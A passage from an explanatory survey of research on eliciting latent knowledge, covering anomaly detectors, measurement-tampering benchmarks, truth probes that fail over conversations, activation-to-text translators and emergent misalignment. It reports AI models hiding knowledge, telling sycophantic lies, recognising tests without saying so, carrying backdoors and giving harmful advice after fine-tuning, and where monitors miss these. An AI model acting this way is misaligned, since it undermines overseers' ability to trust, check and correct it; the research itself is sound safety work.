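The reporters give different answers only in the last row. Nobody can reliably label this case from the video, whereas anyone can label a white cat. If people could recognise the fake, the human simulator would also answer "no".

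Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator, over the direct translator. If a person is fooled even once during training, the human simulator fits the data better, because only it can reproduce the mistake. Armstrong saw the same bias in wireheading.

### Why the example uses Bayesian networks

To describe the two reporters exactly, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor works out probabilities in a large Bayesian network and that a person reasons with a different one. The person's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

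The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the person's categories they fall into. The human simulator passes only the video and the actions to a copy of the person's network and returns that network's answer. It does not use the predictor's variables for points in space.

The predictor would be an ordinary deep network with no named variables to inspect, and the Bayesian network is one possibility for what it might be computing inside. Christiano and colleagues expected a real predictor to be messier. They chose the simple picture because, in their research, one person proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case in which it would fail. A method that fails with a simple predictor will probably fail with a messy one too.

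The picture shows that a translation can be simple even when the two networks divide up the world very differently. But the reporter that training would find depends on which one is easier to learn, and the picture doesn't show that. Copying a person's reasoning could be easier than translating a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones.

### What correct feedback can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. They used causal influence diagrams, which are like Bayesian networks but also include an agent's decisions and rewards. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed, so an honest agent can be wrong.

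One of their examples is a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss some subtle bugs elsewhere. A system that says whether the code is correct and a system that says what the engineer would say then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method favours neither, it may produce the second. Friedl and colleagues proved this for any method whose feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, as long as the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them, then any system that earns the most reward imitates the evaluator.

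The proof of the main result is short, because rewards can't separate two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces the wrong system. Real training methods have biases, such as simplicity bias, that could favour the right system or the wrong one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the people have the same set of variables. Their result therefore covers a conflict between two readings of "the diamond is safe", but not a system whose model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

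Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal for telling the reporters apart. It imagines two possible worlds with identical camera views, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone, and rewards reporters for being sensitive to the difference. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both. But a reporter could be sensitive to some other difference between the worlds, so this test can rule out the human simulator without showing that the reporter is the direct translator.

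Another idea is to train many reporters and investigate whenever any of them outputs that the diamond is gone. This is the ensemble method from earlier, with the added requirement that training must not have rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other. DivDis and D-BAT reward disagreement between heads, so an alarm from one of their heads would be weaker evidence of a theft.

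### Asking how the answer came about

All these methods compare answers. The Alignment Research Center's November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes examining how a single network arrived at its answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means learning what internal activity normally produces an answer, then flagging any case where different activity produced it.

For the vault, you would start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is there. You would then look for an explanation of why the predictor keeps showing the diamond. Perhaps its computation represents a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the camera in the same way. When a new plan also leads to a video of a diamond, you would check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If a thief leaves a fake, the video is unchanged but the explanation no longer applies,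 because the arrangement of atoms changed.

Unlike novelty detection, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags any input that the network processes in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary. It can also detect differences in processing that don't appear in the output. For example, a language model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may answer "yes" based on the first statement or based on the second, and the output is the same in both cases.

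The post suggests testing the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In every training case where one sensor detects a live cell and a second sensor detects one 200 steps later, a single glider has passed both. In a new case, two different gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, and a successful detector would flag the new one from the activity of the network that predicted the readings.

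The Alignment Research Center did not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation" when it published the post, and it warned that finding explanations for a real network might be impossible. Experimenters have therefore used a cruder substitute. They record a network's internal activity on trusted examples and flag new examples where the activity looks statistically different. Like other forms of novelty detection, this can raise false alarms, because a harder question may produce unusual activity even if the network answers it by the usual method.

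### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for such detectors. They fine-tuned language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and by a faulty rule when the name "Bob" appeared. They did this with eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and 12 sets of questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. Four of the question sets were:

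| Question | Bob's rule | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | The smaller number is small |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is it in the Eastern Hemisphere? | Larger cities |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the largest city there? | Larger cities |
| Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? | Books with more reader ratings |

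Bob's rule often gives the right answer. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so a quirky model answers "yes" for both Alice and Bob. For New York, it answers "yes" for Alice and "no" for Bob. Comparing outputs can therefore expose Bob's rule on New York but not on Tokyo, whereas a mechanistic detector should flag it in both cases.

Mallen and colleagues gave the detector only Alice's easy questions, from the easiest quarter of each set, and tested it on the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check only simple cases. Their detector works in four steps:

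1. For each layer of the network, train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the network's internal activity. Here the concept is the correct answer.
2. Run Alice's easy questions through the network and record the outputs of all the probes. Each question gives a list of numbers, *x*, with one number per layer.
3. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together.
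4. Score each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the average, √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

This distance accounts for normal patterns between layers. Suppose two probes' outputs each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A question that gives outputs of 1 and 1 has a distance of about 1.0. A question that gives 1 and −1 has a distance of about 4.5, although neither output is unusual by itself.

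Mallen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.95 with the best kinds of probe. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example, here one of Bob's hard questions, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, here one of Alice's. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most of the arithmetic tasks scored close to 1. The lowest scores, between about 0.7 and 0.9, came from the questions about capitals, authors and science, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob, so the probes had less of a difference to detect.

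A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise mostly false alarms if Bob's answers are rare. If the scores for Alice's and Bob's answers follow bell curves of the same width, a detector set to flag 1% of Alice's answers would catch about half of Bob's. If Bob's rule produced only one answer in a thousand, there would be about 20 false alarms for every real one.

### More names, lower scores

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out a loophole in the test. Every trusted example contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. The group's harder version used 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who use Bob's rule. The trusted examples contained four names from the first group, and the test used the other twelve from that group and twelve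 from the second. All the test names were new to the detector, and scores fell on many of the tasks.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a wide range of detectors on this version. Some had only the trusted examples, while others could also use all the unlabeled test examples, which makes it easier to spot a cluster of odd ones. The table gives the best average AUROC for each kind of detector.

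| Model | Trusted examples only | Unlabelled test examples as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.791 |

The higher scores apply when developers can collect suspicious answers over time to improve the detector. Developers who need to stop a dangerous action the first time it happens would have to rely on the left-hand column. With an AUROC of 0.76 and the same bell-curve assumption as before, an alarm that flags 1% of normal answers would catch only about 9% of anomalous ones.

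The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task scored at least 0.97 on both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 for Mistral but 0.581 for Llama, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for those questions. On several other low-scoring tasks, Llama had not learned the rule, so the detectors had little to find. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks, but that the method might be good enough for low-stakes uses.

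The science questions show how easy it is to mistake novelty for a new mechanism. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained on very few "false" answers would flag nearly every hard question as unusual, whichever character was answering. The best detector for these questions scored 0.642 on Mistral.

One result does support looking inside the network. The best detector for Mistral scored 0.926 on questions where the two rules give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they give different answers. A method that compares outputs could not have distinguished the rules when their answers matched. The detector may have been responding to how the network represents the type of character rather than to the rule itself, but the network uses that information to choose a rule, so detecting it is still reasonable.

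Running several detectors at once added little. The scores of detectors based on the network's activity correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across tasks and layers, so these detectors tended to succeed and fail in the same places. Detectors based on *attribution*, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced, were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.6. Still, simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

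### Comparing an answer with trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, made small changes to the network's weights instead of measuring its internal activity. Their method makes many such changes and records how each one affects the network's loss on a set of trusted examples and on its own answer to the new input. If the network recognises a new photograph of an airplane by its wings, a change that weakens wing detection will raise the loss on both that photograph and trusted photographs of airplanes. If something else produced the answer "airplane", the losses will be less closely correlated, and the method flags the input.

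Their explanation of why this works relies on flat directions, as local ensembles do. Here, these are changes to the weights that hardly affect the loss on trusted examples. An abnormal mechanism that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mostly on these directions, while normal answers should depend more on the other directions.

They tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a network and a particular trigger sets off. In language models, the trigger made the model give a fixed hostile reply. When the trigger was a simple tag, the method's AUROC was between 0.987 and 1.000 for two models at several stages of training. With a subtler trigger, which depended on whether a short biography described a software engineer, the method scored 0.982. The best of four methods based on internal activity scored 0.761, and the standard Mahalanobis detector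 scored 0.554, barely better than guessing.

These scores don't show that the method would catch a normal-looking answer with an abnormal cause, because a fixed hostile reply is easy to notice without a detector. The image experiments are closer to the vault problem, because the backdoored networks gave ordinary labels such as "airplane". Keenan and colleagues scored these with a rating that rewards blocking the backdoor and penalises lost accuracy on ordinary images. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.59. They set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the best rating, which a user without labelled backdoor images couldn't do.

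The method takes more computation than a check of internal activity, which usually needs only one pass through the network. It also requires examples where people trust both the network's answers and its reasoning. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computation to pick out suspicious cases, and then their own method to confirm them.

An alarm doesn't reveal information that the network leaves out of its answers. To study how to recover this information, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In all their settings, the most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes other work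 that trains decoders to interpret a network's internal activity. Instead, the paper proposes training a second personality within the model to report on it.

### When the measurements look good

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built practical tests based on the vault, two of which were later used to test ACE. The detector has to distinguish *real positives*, where the measurements look good because the outcome is good, from *fake positives*, where the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post introducing the datasets, describes this task as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, and probably the most important and tractable one.

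There are four tasks:

| Task | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program leaves a diamond object in a list | Three printed properties of the list |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description requires | Whether it passes its test cases |

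Each task has a trusted set and a more varied untrusted set, as in the ACE experiments. In the function correctness task, the trusted functions are at most four lines long. The detector can learn from the measurements in both sets but is not given the true outcomes in the untrusted set. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the fake positives themselves and did not train an AI to tamper with anything.

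They began with a language model that had learned to predict the measurements, on the theory that it would need to represent the true outcome to predict them well. They then tried several ways of finding that representation:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering*, the best method in the ACE comparison, trains a probe on contradictory measurements, then uses it on cases in which they all look good.
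- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the network's activity that encodes "all the measurements look good", then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted set.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves untrusted cases with any bad measurement out of the training for the overall prediction, so that the model has less reason to base this prediction on signs of tampering.

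A probe trained on the true outcomes served as the ideal for comparison. All four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond task, and the three that use probes also did so on the stories. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the remaining gap to the ideal on these two tasks is nearly closed, and in another that it is still large. The later ACE experiments, in which probing for evidence of tampering scored close to 1 on both tasks, fit the first description better.

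The other two tasks were harder. On text properties, the same technique beat the baselines but performed well below the ideal. On function correctness, no technique did significantly better than the baselines. The data for these tasks contain no strong traces of failed tampering, so the most successful technique had much less to learn from. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 for predicting whether all the measurements would look good, compared with more than 0.9 on the first two tasks. A model that can't predict which tests a function will pass may not represent whether the function is correct, which would leave little latent knowledge to elicit.

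The 2025 ACE experiments did not include text properties or function correctness, so they do not show whether detection has improved on the harder tasks. Roger and colleagues considered function correctness the closest of the four tasks to a problem developers would soon face, because a program that passes its tests can still be wrong.

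## A language model whose representation of truth shifts

The detectors that caught Bob's answers and the tampered measurements mostly relied on probes. A probe trained to read a concept from one kind of input works on another only if the network represents the concept the same way in both. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with truth, because a reliable truth probe could show when a model's output contradicts what the model represents as true. Several truth probes that were almost perfect on their training statements have failed on negated statements, certain kinds of lie, and questions asked late in a conversation.

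### Finding a direction for truth

The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run each one through the model and record the activity at one layer. This is a list of numbers, *h*. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the list has 8,192 entries.
3. Find a list of weights, *w*, that makes the score *w* · *h* high for true statements and low for false ones. The simplest choice is the average activity for the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Researchers call *w* a direction, because the score measures how far the activity lies along it.
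4. Test the direction on new statements of the same kind, then on statements with a different form, topic or context.

An invented example shows why the last part of step 4 matters. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is +3 for familiar phrasing and −3 for unfamiliar phrasing. If every true training statement has familiar phrasing and every false one has unfamiliar phrasing, the average activity is (1, 3) for true statements and (−1, −3) for false ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 6).

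| Statement | Truth | Familiarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (training) | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Paris is in Japan (training) | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| Bats are blind | −1 | 3 | 16 |
| Nauru's parliament is in Yaren | 1 | −3 | −16 |

The probe makes no mistakes in training but gets both new statements wrong. On a test of such statements, its AUROC would be 0, meaning it separates true from false perfectly but with the labels swapped. The model represents truth accurately throughout. The probe gives familiarity three times as much weight only because familiarity varied more.

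One control is to test how well the words alone predict the labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements from an influential 2023 study of truth directions, without using any model's activations. Their accuracy was close to chance on most of the datasets, so the original probes must have used more than wording. But a wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers should come first. On the same test, the published probe for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored 7%, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. The smaller model's probe therefore failed almost exactly as the wording classifier did. This control can't detect reliance on familiarity, which depends on what the model saw in training.

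Negation causes a similar reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, which they classified almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. When the statements were negated, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers worked well. The early layers may associate "Paris" with "France" before the network has combined this with the word "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

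### Retraining the probe

A probe can fail for at least three reasons. It may have learned the wrong feature, as in the invented example. The model's concept of truth may have shifted, so that the same activity marks true statements in one context and false ones in another. Or the model may never have had a single concept of truth, only separate ones for subjects such as arithmetic and geography. Better training statements would fix a probe that learned the wrong feature, but they may not help if the model has no stable concept of truth.

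When a probe fails in a new setting, training another one there helps to narrow down the cause. If the new probe works, the model's activity still separates true from false in that setting. If it fails too, the old probe's direction wasn't the only problem.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, applied this control to ten models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They took statements from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, for a total of more than 2,000 probes. Some probes were linear and others small neural networks. A third method used the model's probability of answering "true".

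Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability the model gives to each successive word. On the simplest dataset, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on the original statements with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores fell as perplexity rose, even though every probe had been trained on the altered statements. On a harder dataset, the scores fell about as quickly when the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly. The effect varied a lot between models. With the neural-network probes, the slope (0 would mean no loss) was −1.53 for the largest Llama model and only −0.07 for the smallest Gemma model.

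Earlier probes trained on ordinary statements had failed on negated ones, but the retrained neural-network probes performed no worse on them. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier failure to the probes rather than to the models' representations. The other changes seem to have weakened the representation itself.

Both conclusions need some caution. A probe trained only on negated statements could succeed by learning to label unfamiliar pairings of city and country as true, since statements like "Paris is not in Japan" are correct. A single probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements, like the ones from the middle layers, is better evidence of a concept of truth. A retrained probe can also fail because the statement is too garbled for the model to process. If typos make a city's name unrecognizable, the probe may fail even though the model encodes the city's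 location.

### One concept of truth or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that models have no universal representation of truth. It compared linear probes trained on different datasets and found that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. A probe trained on one dataset worked on another only when the directions for the two datasets were better aligned.

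Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that poor transfer may only mean that a probe missed a general direction that exists. They wrote or collected statements of five kinds, which were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. They also built two sets of lies:

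- For *sycophantic lies*, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. A lie was a case where the model dropped its original answer for the user's.
- For *expectation-inverted lies*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then went against what the user expected, so Ying and colleagues counted it as the lie.

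In Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the data did about as well in each domain as the best probe for that domain.

That result is evidence against the model having only separate concepts, but it isn't conclusive, because a joint probe could succeed by adding several local directions together. The probe also can't be simply measuring truth, because it has to score true statements high in most of the data and low where the model is pretending to be dishonest.

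Ying and colleagues found evidence of both general and local truth directions by removing directions from the model's activity one at a time. The first five directions they extracted from all the domains together were at right angles to one another, and each was accurate in every domain. After they removed the most general directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain, but their accuracy fell towards chance in others.

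They then tested whether the model uses these directions by adding each one to the model's activity and measuring the effect on its answers. Adding a domain-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while adding the general direction made it slightly less confident in them. A probe can therefore read a direction accurately even if the model doesn't use it to produce true answers, and that direction may be a poor guide to what the model does next.

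The concept can also shift between versions of a model. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

### Truth over a conversation

A single conversation can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and made "yes" the correct answer to half of them. They gave the model each question with each possible answer, recorded its activity as it processed "Yes" or "No", and fitted a direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

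For a set of questions, their margin score is

margin = Σ [ φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer) ]

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question *q*. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the probe tends to mark the wrong answers as factual.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user declares that it is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers. The exchange was enough to reverse the margin on questions the probe had not trained on. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the truth. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by the real facts, and found a direction that worked both with and without the prompt.

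The researchers tested the new direction on two conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. Gemma didn't write either conversation, but was given the text as if it had taken part. The margin for basic facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect.

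The model's own answers changed in the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

People can dispute which answers about a model's consciousness are correct, and the researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous. That conversation is also more worrying for monitoring, because the model got every chakra question wrong and a truth probe would have tended to classify those wrong answers as factual. Testing the probe on basic facts at that point would have suggested that it was still working.

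Lampinen and colleagues think the representation follows the role the model is playing. When they gave Gemma a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories about a civilisation inside the sun and about a conscious language model had much less effect, presumably because they were openly fictional. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies reversed much of the shift in the margin, though it stayed below zero. The changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

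These results could mean that the model's representation of truth shifts with the role. They could also mean that the probe learned the wrong feature, such as "true according to the current speaker", and the opposite-day examples may not have been varied enough to rule that out. Training a probe on many different conversations and testing it on new ones could help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe worked, the model would have had a stable representation of truth that the earlier probe missed.

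Intervening on a direction can also work in one long conversation and fail in another. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to the model's activity just before it answers. With no earlier conversation, pushing the activity along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. In the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as with no earlier conversation. Because this direction was fitted at a different point in the text from the directions that flipped, the test doesn't show whether the model uses those directions.

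### Disagreement between probes

An ensemble of probes takes much less compute than an ensemble of language models, since all the probes can read the same activity. It should help when some probes have learned the wrong feature and others haven't. On negated statements, for example, probes from the early layers give reversed answers while those from the middle layers are mostly right. Comparing them would reveal the problem, but it would also flag many ordinary sentences containing "not".

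This alarm would fail in these conversations, because an ensemble of probes would mostly have agreed on the wrong answers. Directions fitted with and without the opposite-day examples flipped in much the same way, and so did directions from different layers, starting at the layer where probes could reliably read factuality. Lampinen and colleagues also tried an unsupervised method, which looks for a direction that classifies yes-or-no questions consistently, without using labels. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that were at least 90% accurate on basic facts. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than guessing even on basic facts, so they might have disagreed with each other more, but on harmless questions too.

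Ying and colleagues have a measure that at first looks like a solution. For two probe directions *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity in the new domain. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But one probe in each pair had trained on labelled examples from the new domain. Someone with those labels could test the old probe directly, and someone without them can only compare old probes, which may all fail together.

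A monitor could instead ask the model the same question with and without the earlier conversation, and raise an alarm if the probe's classification changed. That should catch the chakras case, because the probe starts out mostly right. The monitor would need to allow for legitimate changes, since the correct answer to "Is the meeting on Tuesday?" can depend on what the user said earlier.

### Translating activity into text

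A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, while a description of the model's activity in words could also mention properties nobody had thought to look for, such as the role the model is playing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduces a way to produce such descriptions. It uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activity *h* and writes a description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activity. Training rewards the pair for making the squared difference between *h* and ĥ small.

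This reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when the two models began as exact copies. The developers therefore first train both on examples that pair activity with a Claude-written summary of the preceding text. This also gives the descriptions a sensible starting point.

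Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. In most of the evaluations, the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning. In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents found the underlying cause in 12% of runs when they had the descriptions but not the model's training data, and almost never with the other tools.

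The details are much less reliable than the general themes. The Decoder gives an accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotations or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which seems necessary at that level of accuracy.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is right. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a letter about the harvest" whenever the activity concerns French banks. The reconstructor can learn this code and reproduce the activity perfectly, but the description would mislead a person reading it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed such private codes in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier experiment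 in which descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activity better than the descriptions did.

The translators can also have the problem they might help detect, because they learn what activity means from a particular model and range of text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused translators on lightly fine-tuned versions of the models the translators were trained on. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. This result is encouraging for small changes to a model, but it doesn't show whether a description stays accurate when a conversation reverses what a direction represents.

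Anthropic is nevertheless putting more work into such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

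## Fine-tuned language models: which lesson did the data teach?

A long conversation can change how a language model represents truth, but the change doesn't carry over to the next conversation. *Fine-tuning* has lasting effects because it changes the model's weights. It trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to add a skill or a style. These examples cover far fewer situations than the model will later be used in, so they are usually consistent with more than one lesson.

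A model fine-tuned on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code. It could also learn to be the kind of assistant that harms users. Both lessons fit every training example, but they lead to different behavior when a bored user asks for something to do.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of this kind. The model partly learned the broader lesson, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Its answers to questions unrelated to code included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

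To measure the effect, the researchers had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. Most answers didn't count as misaligned, even on the selected questions. The model had learned a blend, like the pet classifier that relied partly on colour.

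A control experiment suggests that the code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure programs but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, presumably because a helpful teacher would also write that code. Two other results weaken this evidence. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version becomes misaligned when a prompt contains cues from its training. In Nadaf's test on a smaller model, the educational code produced slightly more misaligned answers than the ordinary insecure code.

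Many other kinds of data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer it writes. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

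That could explain why the broad lesson does so well. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the broad lesson is the easier solution for the model. If so, this is another case of simplicity bias, with "harmful assistant" as the simple feature instead of fur colour.

Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to their training data, so "harmful assistant everywhere" doesn't describe the result well either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this closeness in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same also reduced the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

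Some reported effects may also come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Old names for birds

A model can learn a broad lesson instead of a narrow one even when its training data contains nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that nobody uses any more. The narrow lesson is "use old names for birds", and the broad one is "answer as if this were the 19th century". According to *Homeopathic Learning*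 (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the model took on a broad 19th-century persona, although the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

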